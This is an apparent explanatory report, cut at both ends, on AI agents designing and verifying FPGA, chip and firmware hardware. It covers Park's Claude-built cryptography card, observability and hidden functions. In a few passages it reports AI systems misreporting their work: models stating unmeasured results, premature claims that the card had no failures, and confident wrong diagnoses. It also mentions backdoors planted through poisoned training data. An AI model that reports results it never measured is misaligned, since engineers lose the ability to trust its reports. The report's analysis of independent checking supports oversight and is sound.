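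The golden reference should also come from a source other than the designing model. Zheng and colleagues point out that coverage and simulator output are enough to judge test inputs, but that a full testbench also needs a faithful source of correct answers. The designing model can therefore generate any number of switch presses, provided that it does not determine how the motor should respond. An engineer could write the reference for the cut-off in a few lines of Python. Writing one for a processor is a large project, and teams will be tempted to hand it to the same AI. FormalRTL's proofs depended on reference programs that people had written by hand.

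The agent also shouldn't decide whether to accept the design. The company can freeze the submitted files, run its own copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't alter, and include tests the agent has never seen. A person should approve every waiver and every change to an assertion. The safety standards for cars and aircraft also require some independence between those who do the work and those who check it.

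These measures stop an AI from approving its own misreading, but people misread and forget things too, as Knight and Leveson's students did. If whoever wrote the requirement never considered a driver pressing the switch repeatedly, the golden reference and the tests will omit that case too.

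## Errors that appear only on the physical device

An error is observable if the designer, human or AI, can find evidence of it in a file. Most errors are observable in simulation. When the 13-bit motor cut-off fails a test, an engineer can open the waveform, a record of every signal on every tick, and see the count go from 8,191 to zero. In a real car door, the engineer sees only a motor that keeps running, and a missing counter, a slow clock and a stuck relay all look the same. The slow clock would not show up in any design file. If it runs at 900 ticks a second instead of 1,000, a count of 10,000 takes 11.1 seconds rather than 10, even though the RTL is correct.

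Some chips contain tracing hardware that records internal signals while the chip runs. According to *A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug* (2020), this hardware can record only a few signals, and electrical disturbances make the recordings noisy and incomplete. Hundreds or thousands of different sequences of events may fit one recording. *Feature Engineering for Scalable Application-Level Post-Silicon Debugging* (2021) points out that engineers must choose the signals before manufacture, so they discover that an important one is missing only when they need it. On an FPGA, they can add a probe and rebuild the circuit, but the new build may move the wiring and make the fault disappear. *Chat Debugging* (2026) adds that faults in finished chips are hard to repeat or trigger on purpose.

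An AI agent usually has less information about a device than an engineer at a workbench does. It can't tell that a relay has clicked or that a chip is hot unless somebody connects an instrument and passes on the reading.

### What the design files leave out

A signal must be steady at the next storage cell for a short time before and after the clock ticks. Engineers call any time to spare "slack". AMD's *Understanding Timing Reports* treats a transfer as safe if the slack is positive both before and after the tick. AMD's *Max and Min Delay Analysis* (2022) requires four analyses to allow for differences in manufacturing and operating conditions. An AI can read the resulting report, but the report contains predictions for chips of that type rather than measurements of the chip on the board.

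Temperature can hide a timing error. According to *FPGA Energy Efficiency by Leveraging Thermal Margin* (2019), a signal takes 0.85 times as long to pass through an FPGA's switch box at 40 °C as it does at the worst-case temperature. Suppose the clock allows 2 nanoseconds and a path takes 2.1 at the worst-case temperature. If the whole path speeds up by the same factor, it takes about 1.8 nanoseconds on a cool workbench, and the device works. A correct timing report would flag this path, but if someone gave the timing tool the wrong clock speed, the report could miss it, and the team could test for weeks before the device failed in a hot enclosure.

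Extra safety margin does not always help. *In-Situ Timing Diagnosis of PDN and Configuration-Upset-Induced Routing Delay Degradation* (2026) reports that power supply disturbances slow down an FPGA fairly evenly, while changes in the routing slow down small areas that a general margin may not protect. Routing is also a problem when an FPGA is nearly full, because the tool has to send wires on detours and a small change to one block can slow down an unrelated path.

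Resets can also cause errors. An asynchronous reset, which does not wait for the clock, has to end at a safe moment relative to the clock tick, or some cells may start earlier than others. A reset may also clear one block but leave old data in the next. If the device is plugged into a computer, the driver and the connecting bus hold data too. A byte left over from one program can shift every byte of the next program's result, and a simulation of the RTL alone can miss this error because it includes neither the driver nor the bus.

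Synthesis tools occasionally produce a circuit that differs from its source. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists such mismatches in AMD's Vivado and the open-source tool Yosys. An equivalence check should catch these without a physical device.

The fault may also lie in the individual chip rather than the design. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that defective data-centre chips escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. *ITHICA* (2026) explains that some defects produce wrong bits only at certain temperatures, clock frequencies or levels of supply noise, so they can look much like a timing error in the design. Running the same design on a second board is a simple way to tell a chip defect from a design error.

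### An encryption card built with Claude

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of AI working on such problems. Jungmin Park of the carmaker Lucid Motors, the only developer, worked with Anthropic's Claude models to build an FPGA card for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The models could read files, run tools and start further agents. The card plugs into a computer and runs two standard methods. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures.

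From January to June 2026, the project logged 232 tasks and about 26,000 lines of new or changed code. Park set the tasks, supplied build reports and waveforms, and reviewed every artifact before it went into the simulator, the synthesis tool or the card. Of the tasks, 166 (71.6%) succeeded. Tasks counted as successes if they eventually met their acceptance criteria, even if they needed retries or human corrections. Tasks that Park abandoned or reversed counted as failures.

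| Type of task | Tasks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 53 | 85% |
| Host software and tools | 10 | 80% |
| Releases, infrastructure and project management | 14 | 79% |
| Research and architecture | 13 | 77% |
| Debugging | 47 | 74% |
| RTL generation | 7 | 71% |
| Verification | 33 | 70% |
| Review and audit | 3 | 67% |
| Synthesis and optimization | 38 | 53% |
| Integration and bring-up (getting the card to work) | 14 | 50% |

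A person edited the result in 88 (49.2%) of the 179 tasks for which the logs record whether this happened. The logs lack this information for the other 53 tasks, so the true share across all 232 could be anywhere from 38% to 61%. The most common corrections were to RTL logic and signal timing (24 tasks), documentation (19) and host software (18). Because of these edits, the success rates describe Park and Claude working together and would probably be lower for Claude alone.

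The monthly success rate fell from 88% in April to 41% in May, when the card first ran in a computer. Weaker models probably did not cause the drop, because the two least successful types of task used Opus 4.8 the most, and it was the strongest model the project used regularly.

### A check that decided too early

To sign a message, ML-DSA calculates a candidate signature and checks whether several thousand numbers, called coefficients, are within set limits. If any coefficient is too large, the signer discards the candidate and tries again. The number of attempts depends on the message.

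On Park's card, these coefficients were in a memory that takes two clock ticks to deliver a value. One check had to read 1,536 of them, but it ended as soon as it had requested them all, so the last one or two arrived too late to be checked. This seldom mattered, because those coefficients were usually within the limits, or another one had already caused a rejection. But for one message, the fifth candidate had a single coefficient out of range, and it was the last to arrive. The card accepted this candidate, whereas a correct signer would have gone on to the eighth. The resulting signature failed verification.

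The card had passed all its known-answer tests, which compare its outputs with correct answers for a fixed set of inputs. It had also passed a random run of about 84,000 checks, and the team then claimed too early that the card had no failures. A later random run drew on about 2,200 test vectors (prepared inputs) and found the message that failed. The team misdiagnosed the failure twice before noticing that the same message gave the same wrong signature every time. They fixed it by letting each check run one or two ticks longer.

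Adding more fixed tests can help catch this kind of defect. Park and colleagues disagree, arguing that each test reaches only a certain number of retries, but *ACVP ML-DSA JSON Specification* (Celi, 2025) gives fixed tests from the US standards institute NIST that trigger every reason for rejection, including one test with 111 rejections at the card's security level. Those tests could still have missed this defect, because nobody designed them to make the last coefficient the only bad one. But once an engineer has thought of that case, a search can find a message that triggers it, and that message becomes a fixed test. Celi also warns that some rejections are rare enough to make random testing difficult, so a team needs both methods.

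The memory's delay is part of the RTL, so the defect was also not strictly physical, and a simulation of the same message should have shown the same error. The card's main advantage was speed. A signature takes about half a million clock cycles, so a simulation running at a plausible 50,000 cycles a second would take about five weeks to produce 300,000 signatures. The card produced that many in eight hours, along with other work.

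### The long random run

Park's team stopped relying on known-answer tests alone to decide whether a design was ready. Each build now had to match a golden reference byte for byte in simulation, pass the known-answer tests, match the reference again on the card, and then pass a long run of randomized operations.

The main run lasted eight hours and made 779,945 checks across six operations without a failure. The rule of three gives a separate 95% upper bound on the failure rate of each operation except the last. That operation was tested only four times, which is too few for the rule, so the table gives the exact bound.

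| Operation | Checks | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a message, then verify the signature | 301,343 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Agree on a secret key with ML-KEM | 295,673 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Set up an ML-DSA key | 72,625 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Erase keys | 72,562 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Reject an altered signature | 37,738 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Set up an ML-KEM key | 4 | 53% |

At the upper bound, a card that signed 1,000 messages a day would produce a bad signature about every 100 days. This figure assumes that the test messages were independent random samples of what the card will sign in use. Repeating a test adds almost no information, because a design error gives the same result for the same inputs. If the 301,343 signings had used only 2,200 different vectors, as in the run that found the defect, the bound would be about one in 730.

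The run also has to detect every wrong signature. According to its description, it verified each signature, which is a weaker check than comparing every byte with a golden reference. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a follow-up project, reports that the card's own verifier did not check some coefficients. If the run used that verifier, as seems likely, a signature with one of those coefficients out of range could have passed.

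The bound also applies only to one card under that day's conditions. An eight-hour run in one place provides little evidence about a hot enclosure, another copy of the FPGA or a part that wears out over years, like the transistor in Intel's Cougar Point chipset.

In the follow-up, AI agents found four flaws in the original design while reviewing and redesigning the card for a larger FPGA. The known-answer tests had revealed none of them. Two of the flaws were in the verifier, which left the coefficients unchecked and was missing checks on another part of the signature, the hint. The long run had included 37,738 altered signatures, and the card rejected them all, so evidently none had an error that only the missing checks would catch. The other two flaws let hostile software on the host computer recover a protected key. They never made an output wrong, so comparing outputs could not have revealed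 them.

A long random run is a good way to find rare wrong answers to ordinary requests. Malformed inputs need separate tests, and checking that secrets stay on the chip requires proofs or reviews.

### Ten wrong diagnoses

Park and colleagues describe ten episodes in which Claude, or Park acting on its advice, confidently settled on a wrong explanation. In one, about one in 20 operations stalled, and the team attributed this to an unreliable driver. The cause was a register on the card that kept an old command after a soft reset, which clears only part of the card. The test program reset the card after each stall and carried on, so nobody had to investigate the stalls. Correcting the register reduced the stalls in 500 operations from 24 to one, and a further 1,500 operations had none.

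The paper gives the length of this misdiagnosis as months in one place and weeks in two others. It was probably less than seven weeks, because the first build that could run in a computer is dated 4 May and the log entry about the misdiagnosis is dated 19 June.

The team also made the opposite mistake, blaming the RTL for three errors that were in the software on the host computer. In one case, the program was waiting for the card to send the result of a verification, but the card only stores that result in a register. The team tried twice to repair the RTL before it noticed this. In another case, about 1,000 bytes left over from earlier work were stuck in the engine that transfers data to the computer, and the team emptied the wrong queue twice. The fix was to run one throwaway operation whenever a program opens the card.

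A fault in the host software, the driver, the transfer engine or the RTL can produce the same wrong bytes, so an exact comparison shows that something failed but not which part. The team eventually found the causes by changing one thing at a time, for example by running the same test from a C program and a Python program, or before and after a full reset. If the test failed with only one program, the fault was probably in that program.

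But in at least four of the ten episodes, a build or a simulation could have provided the evidence:

- The team blamed a shortage of logic cells when the real limit was how densely the tool had packed them, a figure in the build report.
- It expected that a block for deriving keys would not fit on the FPGA, and the block did fit.
- It blamed the RTL for a wrong key until two simulations pointed to the host software.
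- It called a failure "occasional" although it happened in 200 out of 200 attempts, and a simulation of the RTL later reproduced it.

In these cases, the evidence was in a file, or would have been after one more run, but someone still had to think to look for it.

### Whether observability explains the failures

Park and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on hardware tasks to observability, not to the tasks being harder. Their project alone cannot settle this. Documentation passed if Park was satisfied, whereas hardware usually had to match every byte, and this difference alone could explain part of the gap. The logs came from the project, and nobody outside it judged the results. Bring-up had only 14 tasks, so its 50% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

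The 53% success rate for synthesis and optimization doesn't fit this explanation well. An AI can read a timing report or the number of cells in use, yet it still failed almost half of these tasks. Fitting a design into an FPGA that is 98.5% full is hard even when the AI can read every report.

No engineer did the same 232 tasks without AI, so nobody knows whether people would have shown the same pattern.

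A better test keeps the tasks the same and changes what the model can see. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara et al., 2026) does this with six models and four wireless tasks on real devices. In the hardest task, the model had to program a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and a commercial receiver had to accept the data. If a timer on the tag is off by half a percent, the firmware still compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects all the data and no single device shows why.

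Each model tried each task once with ordinary coding tools and the hardware attached, and once through LoopHIL, which takes measurements with laboratory instruments and identifies the device at fault. The models succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts without LoopHIL and 19 with it. On the hardest task, the success rate rose from one in six to five in six. This is good evidence that readable measurements help, although LoopHIL also supplied expert notes and already-tested tools, some of which made the receiver easier to set up.

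When Shah and colleagues repeated one task with a logic analyzer, which records the signals on a pin, completions rose from four to five out of six with LoopHIL but fell from three to two with ordinary tools. Only two of the agents with ordinary tools recorded anything. One saw that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring. The two smallest models reported unmeasured results seven times without LoopHIL and four times with it.

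Difficulty also matters. *ContractHIL-HLS* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow that turns C-like code into FPGA circuits, on tasks where all the results were ordinary files. The workflow failed all 17 tasks in one group, even with five attempts at each. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of algorithmic ability, though a problem with the test set-up could also make every task fail.

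Park's follow-up project was meant to test the explanation but could not, because almost every task succeeded. Of 129 tasks, 126 were accepted, including 39 of the 41 in bring-up. The workflow saved the results of every session on the card as files, which is one way to improve observability. But the project also used newer models, started from an existing design and counted retries as part of the same task. Bring-up still took 58% of the operator's recorded time, though it made up only 32% of the tasks.

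Some errors in the follow-up still appeared only on the card. One bitstream met every timing requirement but returned no data. In another build, a table of constants was blank because a file was missing from the build, and nobody noticed for about three and a half weeks, until the first run in a computer. A third error produced no wrong answers, but the host software waited 30 seconds for each verification. The team noticed the delay only because an agent had written down beforehand how long the test should take. Such predictions take little effort and make physical symptoms like this delay easier to detect, because the measured time can be compared with the expected time.

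Poor observability is therefore a sound explanation for some of the failures, especially the confusion between host software and hardware, but not all. It is also the cause a team can do the most about. *FPGAgent* (2026) describes a workflow that runs AI-written circuits on a physical FPGA and returns the error logs to the AI, along with a database of what caused similar errors before.

All of this depends on engineers being able to reload the device. Park's first card went through dozens of builds and shipped with version 89. With an ASIC, the team would have had to find most of these errors on an FPGA prototype before tape-out.

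## Whether engineers must be able to read the design

Park's team could repair its encryption card because people and AI agents could follow the RTL and find the check that ended too early. As AI writes more hardware, engineers will be responsible for more designs they have not read, and some that nobody can follow. How much this matters depends on why a design is hard to read and what other evidence there is that it works.

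### Four ways a design can be unreadable

An AI-generated design may be too long for engineers to read. The largest reference design in AIChipBench has 31,884 lines of RTL. At an assumed careful review pace of 150 lines an hour, one engineer would need more than five weeks to read it once, and an AI agent could have rewritten it many times by then.

Machine optimization can make even a short design hard to read. An optimizer could replace the motor cut-off's counter with a shift register that steps through 16,383 bit patterns in a scrambled order. This can take less circuitry than a counter that adds one each tick. The circuit would correctly stop the motor at whichever pattern comes up after 10,000 ticks, but the number 10,000 would not appear in the design.

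A design can also be easy to follow line by line but have no record of the reasons for it. The original cut-off clears its counter whenever the driver releases the switch. A reader can see this but can't tell whether somebody chose it or the AI copied it from other timers.

Finally, a circuit may depend on physical effects that its description leaves out, so an engineer could read every line of the description and still not know why the device works.

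### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known circuit of this last kind. Thompson configured one corner of an FPGA using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidate designs and keeps the better ones.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, which would have made the task easy. It had 100 logic cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. The algorithm started from 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the cells. It loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the output. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The run took two to three weeks.

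Thompson then held as many cells as possible at a constant value to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they affected the rest of the circuit electromagnetically or through the power wiring.

The circuit evolved at 31 °C and worked within about 5 °C of that temperature, but its output began to flicker at 23.5 °C and at 43 °C. When Thompson moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, the best design's score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored the score.

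Later experiments explained part of this. The unconnected cells affected the delays of signals that passed through or beside them. But whenever the input was high, all measurable activity stopped within tens of nanoseconds, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly showed how long it had been high. A simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Nobody established how the FPGA stored the length of the pulse, though one guess is a slow build-up of charge.

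Standard tools would have broken this circuit. Synthesis would have deleted the unconnected cells, just as it deletes the 13-bit counter, and an equivalence check would have found nothing wrong.

Ordinary RTL mostly avoids the problem because engineers use a common clock and check the timing, so ones and zeros describe the circuit well. But an AI agent that adjusts a design until it works on one laboratory board does something similar to Thompson's algorithm. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A team using such an agent could do the same and also require a clean timing report.

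### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips use shaped pieces of metal to filter, split and combine signals. Engineers normally build these pieces from familiar shapes. In 2024, a team from Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead divided the area into a grid of squares and let AI choose which to make metal and which to leave empty.

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how the team trained neural networks to predict a pattern's response to radio signals. An evolutionary algorithm then started from 4,000 random patterns, picked those closest to the desired response, changed them at random and repeated the process. It designed a structure 0.3 millimetres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The team had a few of the designs made, and they performed much as the networks had predicted. According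 to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, says the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

Pixelated RFIC passives follow well-understood physics, and a simulator can predict what they do, but engineers lacked an account of what each piece of metal did. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, write that few researchers have studied how such structures work. If one performs differently after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why.

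A company can accept a chip based on measurements even if its engineers cannot read the design, but it should not rely on simulation alone. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) gives this warning about its own method for designing circuit boards, and calls for expert review, manufacturing checks and physical tests before anyone uses the results.

### The argument for doing without reading

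Engineers don't read the netlist of a large chip, which can list millions of gates with machine-made names. They accept it because an equivalence checker has proved that it behaves like the RTL. One could conclude that engineers can trust any design based on proofs, tests and measurements, without reading it and regardless of who or what wrote it. If such evidence is good enough for a netlist from a synthesis tool, it should be good enough for RTL from an AI.

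The comparison with netlists is only partly fair. A synthesis tool applies the same transformations for many customers, so its bugs tend to be found, while a language model writes something new each time. Engineers also look at parts of the netlist when they have a reason to. For example, OpenSecura's sign-off includes a review of the storage cells that have disappeared.

If the evidence that a design is correct is complete, it doesn't matter who made the design. For example, a proof that a new multiplier always matches a trusted one is equally good whether an engineer or an AI designed the new one. But most evidence is incomplete, and its value depends on how often the designer makes mistakes and whether the designer saw the tests.

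The argument is weaker when nobody reads the RTL itself. Engineers can leave the netlist unread because a tool has compared it with RTL that people have read. If the RTL is also unread, people have to read something else that defines correct behaviour.

| What people read instead of the RTL | What a tool can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A golden reference, such as a C program | The RTL gives the same results for every input | Anything the reference omits, often resets and timing |
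| A set of assertions | The RTL never violates them | Behaviour that no assertion mentions |
| Requirements in English | Nothing, until somebody turns them into tests or assertions | Whether those tests or assertions match the requirements, and what they leave out |

Arithmetic designs often have a golden reference, a trusted version to check them against, but Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) write in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* that new designs often do not. Tests alone are a weak substitute. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of the AI-written designs that passed every test in RTLLM, a widely used benchmark, failed formal verification.

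The tests can also be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 236 problems from three benchmarks and found defects in 26. In nine of these, the test contradicted the written task, so a design had to depart from the task to pass. Two AI systems that received feedback from the tests each passed eight of the nine when they used Gemini 4 Argon. A company that looked only at test results would have counted these as successes, but an engineer who compared the RTL with the task could have noticed the conflict.

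The netlist example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a layer can go unread if people have read another layer that fully determines what it should do and a tool has compared the two.

### What a reader can notice

An engineer who reads the design can notice that a requirement is wrong or missing. The five lines of the motor cut-off clear the counter when the driver releases the switch, but they never set it when the chip powers up. The earlier proof assumed that the count starts at zero, but nothing in the RTL guarantees this. In an ASIC, the register could power up holding any number, so if the driver was already pressing the switch, the motor might stop early or not start at all. This error is on the safe side, but the specification does not mention power-up, so a tester working only from the specification might never test that case.

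Reading a design also helps engineers work out why it failed. This was the main difficulty with the radio chips, and Zhou and Sengupta tested whether an AI could help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 text versions of 22 layouts and no tools. They asked it to predict each layout's response and to explain the layout as an equivalent circuit, which is a diagram of ordinary components that would behave the same way.

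The model traced the signal paths and ground connections correctly in all 22 layouts, although it missed one isolated square of metal. Its predictions were well above chance. On the eight layouts from an optimizer, its average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. But it placed the features of the response about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 GHz. Most of the error came from the equivalent circuits, not from the calculations based on them. An engineer who relied on the model's explanation would have understood the layout's connections but could have been wrong about its purpose.

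The model then tried to repair seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change at most 12 squares and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five met their specifications. In one design, it found a block of metal connected only to ground and changed two squares to connect the block to the signal path instead. The simulated loss fell from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, close to the 0.42 the model had predicted.

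Each repair cost about $3.60 in model use. However, Zhou and Sengupta did not try random changes or an automatic search with the same number of simulations, so the model's reading may have contributed less to the repairs than it seems. They also checked the repairs only in simulation. A model can suggest where to look, but an engineer still needs to test its explanation.

Safety engineers need to know what happens when part of the design breaks. If the highest bit of the motor cut-off's counter sticks at one, the count starts at 8,192 and the motor stops after 1.8 seconds, which is only a nuisance. If the same bit sticks at zero, the count never reaches 10,000 and the motor never stops. An engineer can work this out from the RTL in minutes and add a second protection, such as a thermal fuse. A simulator could still try every fault in the scrambled shift register, but the engineer would find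 it much harder to see why some faults are dangerous or whether one fix would cover them all.

### Functions nobody asked for

Suppose the AI adds an input called test_mode that bypasses the cut-off's time limit, perhaps because similar designs have one. Tests written from the requirements would leave this input off, so the cut-off would pass them all. Such tests can confirm the wanted behaviour but can't rule out unwanted behaviour.

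Trying to prove the ten-second assertion would expose the bypass, unless an engineer had told the tool to assume that test_mode is always off. But no assertion about the motor would expose an extra function that doesn't affect the motor, such as a register that lets other chips read a secret key.

Even people who know a design well can miss behaviour of this kind. Janapa Reddi and Tschand cite Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors that carry out instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed. The processors worked as designed, but differences in timing could reveal secrets to other programs. Ordinary functional tests do not check for such leaks.

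The largest study of security weaknesses in AI-written RTL is now mainly of historical interest. In *All Artificial, Less Intelligence*, Gadde, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 design tasks, three for each of ten types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of security weaknesses. Four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA, attempted each task 500 times, producing 60,000 designs. A formal tool then checked whether each design had the weakness in question.

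The two best models passed nearly 60% of the simplest tasks and about a third or fewer of the harder ones. In one task, a block had two registers, the second reserved for future use. The formal check required the reserved register to read as zero, but some designs returned whatever a program had written there. The prompt described the register as reserved without specifying that it should read as zero, so the model had to apply that convention without being told to.

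Gadde and colleagues chose tasks prone to particular weaknesses, so the 60% does not predict what share of ordinary designs would have one. All four models are also long out of date.

Newer models still have trouble with security. In *HardSecBench* (2026), which covers 76 types of weakness, models passed the security checks on 45% of Verilog tasks and 38% of C firmware tasks. The tasks differ from those in the 2024 study, so comparing the two results does not show how much models have improved.

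AI also has difficulty finding and repairing weaknesses. *SecRTL-Bench* (November 2026) tested nine models on realistic blocks. The best overall score was 52 out of 100, or 60 when the models received extra information about types of weakness. All nine models' repairs passed functional tests more often than security tests, so a repaired block could work normally and still be insecure.

An AI's review can also go wrong if the AI misunderstands the design. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) reports a case in which a model did not recognize a module's main purpose, so it left the relevant weakness off its list of things to check and repaired other supposed problems instead. The model also reported weaknesses in two modules that had none.

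These weaknesses are all accidental, but someone could also plant a hidden function, for example by tampering with a model's training data. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that research on defences lags behind research on attacks. More tests of ordinary behaviour give little protection, because the attacker would try to keep the function inactive during them.

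An information-flow check tests whether a secret can influence an output that it should not reach, which can help against both accidents and deliberate hidden functions. A formal tool can compare two copies of a circuit that receive the same inputs but hold different keys. If an output ever differs between them, in value or timing, it carries some information about the key. The engineer has to specify which outputs may depend on the key, since some, such as an encrypted message, must. Nobody has to guess how a leak works, but the check covers only the secrets and outputs that the engineer names, and it misses leaks through physical effects such as power use.

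Engineers can also list every part of the design that no requirement needs or no test exercises, then justify or remove each part. The test_mode bypass would appear on this list because no test had ever switched it on. Reviewers then have much less to read than the whole design, but the method works only if they refuse to waive items they do not understand.

### Stepwise refinement with a recorded derivation

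Between reading every line and reading none, engineers could read the reasons for a design and leave much of the checking to a tool. Li and colleagues base their method on stepwise refinement, an idea from the 1970s. A programmer starts from a precise statement of what a program must do and turns it into code in small steps, each of which preserves the requirements. This takes so much human effort that hardware designers have seldom used it. In the new method, a language model makes the design choices and a program called the refinement engine controls the steps:

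1. The model translates the written requirements into a contract, a formal statement of what the circuit must do. Software checks the contract for contradictions and for outputs that it leaves unconstrained. A model also translates the contract back into plain language and compares it with the original. An engineer can then review and correct it.
2. The engine asks the model one design question at a time, such as which cases to distinguish or what value a register should take next. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, checks the answer. The engine changes the design only if the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the model learns what went wrong and tries again.
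3. A translator with fixed rules turns the result into Verilog or another HDL and records where each line came from.

Their worked example finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers held in registers *a* and *b*. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of the two registers never change. To ensure the circuit finishes, the model might propose that *a* + *b* must fall on every tick. Dafny rejects this because when *a* equals *b*, neither number can shrink without changing the divisor. The model then distinguishes three cases. If *a* is larger, the circuit subtracts *b* from it; if *b* is larger, it subtracts *a* from it; if they are equal, it stops. Starting from 12 and 8, the registers go to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, and the answer is 4.

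For the motor cut-off, the record could look like this:

| Line of RTL | Design decision | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `reg [13:0] count;` | Count ticks in a register that can hold 10,000 | At most ten seconds |
| `if (!switch_held) count <= 0;` | Start again from zero on release | Releasing the switch resets the timer |
| `else if (count < 10000) count <= count + 1;` | Stop counting at 10,000 so that the count cannot roll over | At most ten seconds |
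| `assign motor_on = switch_held && (count < 10000);` | Require both a held switch and time remaining | The motor runs while the driver holds the switch, for at most ten seconds |

A 13-bit register would fail its proof and never reach the table. The test_mode bypass would also fail, because it breaks the ten-second limit. An engineer reading the second row could ask whether releasing the switch should reset the timer. The record would help less with an extra function that the contract neither requires nor forbids, but a reviewer could still question the recorded decision behind it.

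Li and colleagues tested the method on the 236 benchmark problems, 210 of which had no defects. These are the results with Gemini 4 Argon when the systems could not see the benchmark's tests:

| Method | Sound problems passed, out of 210 | Tokens used on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| A single request to the model | 200 | 0.2 million |
| MAGE, a group of agents that write their own tests | 202 | 4.4 million |
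| Stepwise refinement | 201 | 2.6 million |

Stepwise refinement used more than ten times as many tokens as a single request and passed only one more problem, so its pass rate doesn't justify using it. Li and colleagues suspect that the single requests did so well partly because the model had seen the benchmark's solutions in training. Unlike a single request, stepwise refinement produces a proof that each finished design meets its contract and a record of how the design was developed. The proofs took only 13% of the combined running time of the model and the proof tool.

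The method was also better at revealing bad specifications. It passed none of the nine problems whose tests contradicted the written task. Li and colleagues asked for five different designs for each of the eight ambiguous problems, and each time at least two behaved differently from each other. An engineer who saw the difference would know that the specification needed clarifying.

But a proof shows only that a circuit meets its contract, and the contract can be wrong. When Li and colleagues rewrote the nine contradictory tasks to match their tests, the method passed six, with proofs that the circuits met the altered requirements. They acknowledge that engineers still have to confirm that each contract expresses what the device should do. A proven design can also be wrong if the refinement rules, Dafny or the translator has a bug.

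So far, the method has worked only on small designs. The 30 designs in an early version of RTLLM averaged 86 lines, according to Gadde and colleagues, compared with thousands in AIChipBench. A circuit with several clocks must be divided into parts with one clock each, and the method does not yet optimize for speed, power or area. The experiments measured whether designs passed tests, not whether having the record helps engineers find more mistakes or find them faster.

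A company that needs a faster or smaller circuit could keep the derived version as a readable reference and let an AI optimize a copy. An equivalence checker would then compare the two, much as it compares RTL with a netlist today. Engineers could trust the optimized copy's logic without being able to follow it, though someone would still have to read the contract.

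## AI-written firmware

Firmware runs under conditions that most software never runs under, and an update cannot always undo what faulty firmware has done. It can still seem the safest part of a device to hand over to an AI, because it is easier to read than a netlist and easier to change than a chip.

### Code that passes on a desktop and fails in a door

A program on a laptop normally reaches the hardware through an operating system, but firmware often reads and writes hardware registers directly. In the source code, a hardware register looks like any other variable, but the hardware can change its value, and writing to it makes the hardware do something. A register also keeps its last value, so if the firmware crashes just after switching a motor on, the motor keeps running. Many devices therefore have a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts the processor unless the firmware keeps resetting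 the timer.

Firmware also differs from a circuit in how it keeps time. All parts of a circuit work at the same time, so the counter in the RTL motor cut-off counts every tick regardless of what the rest of the chip is doing. A small processor carries out one instruction at a time, so a counter in firmware stays on schedule only if nothing else delays it.

Suppose a carmaker builds the cut-off entirely in firmware, and an AI writes this C code:

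```c
unsigned int count = 0;

void timer_tick(void) {        /* runs 10,000 times a second */
  if (!SWITCH_HELD)         count = 0;
  else if (count < 100000)  count = count + 1;
  MOTOR_ON = SWITCH_HELD && (count < 100000);
}
```

SWITCH_HELD and MOTOR_ON stand for hardware registers. This timer ticks 10,000 times a second, so ten seconds is 100,000 ticks. On a desktop computer, an engineer can replace the two registers with ordinary variables, call the function 110,000 times with the switch held, and see the motor stop on time.

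On a desktop, an `unsigned int` usually has 32 bits. On many small processors it has 16 and can't go above 65,535. On such a processor, the door's count rolls over to zero after about 6.6 seconds and never reaches 100,000, so the motor never stops. The 13-bit register caused the same failure, but this code is correct on one processor and wrong on another.

A wider counter would fix this, but a desktop test can miss other errors too:

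- **Lost ticks.** If another task blocks the timer for too long, some ticks go uncounted. If one in five is lost, the motor runs for 12.5 seconds.
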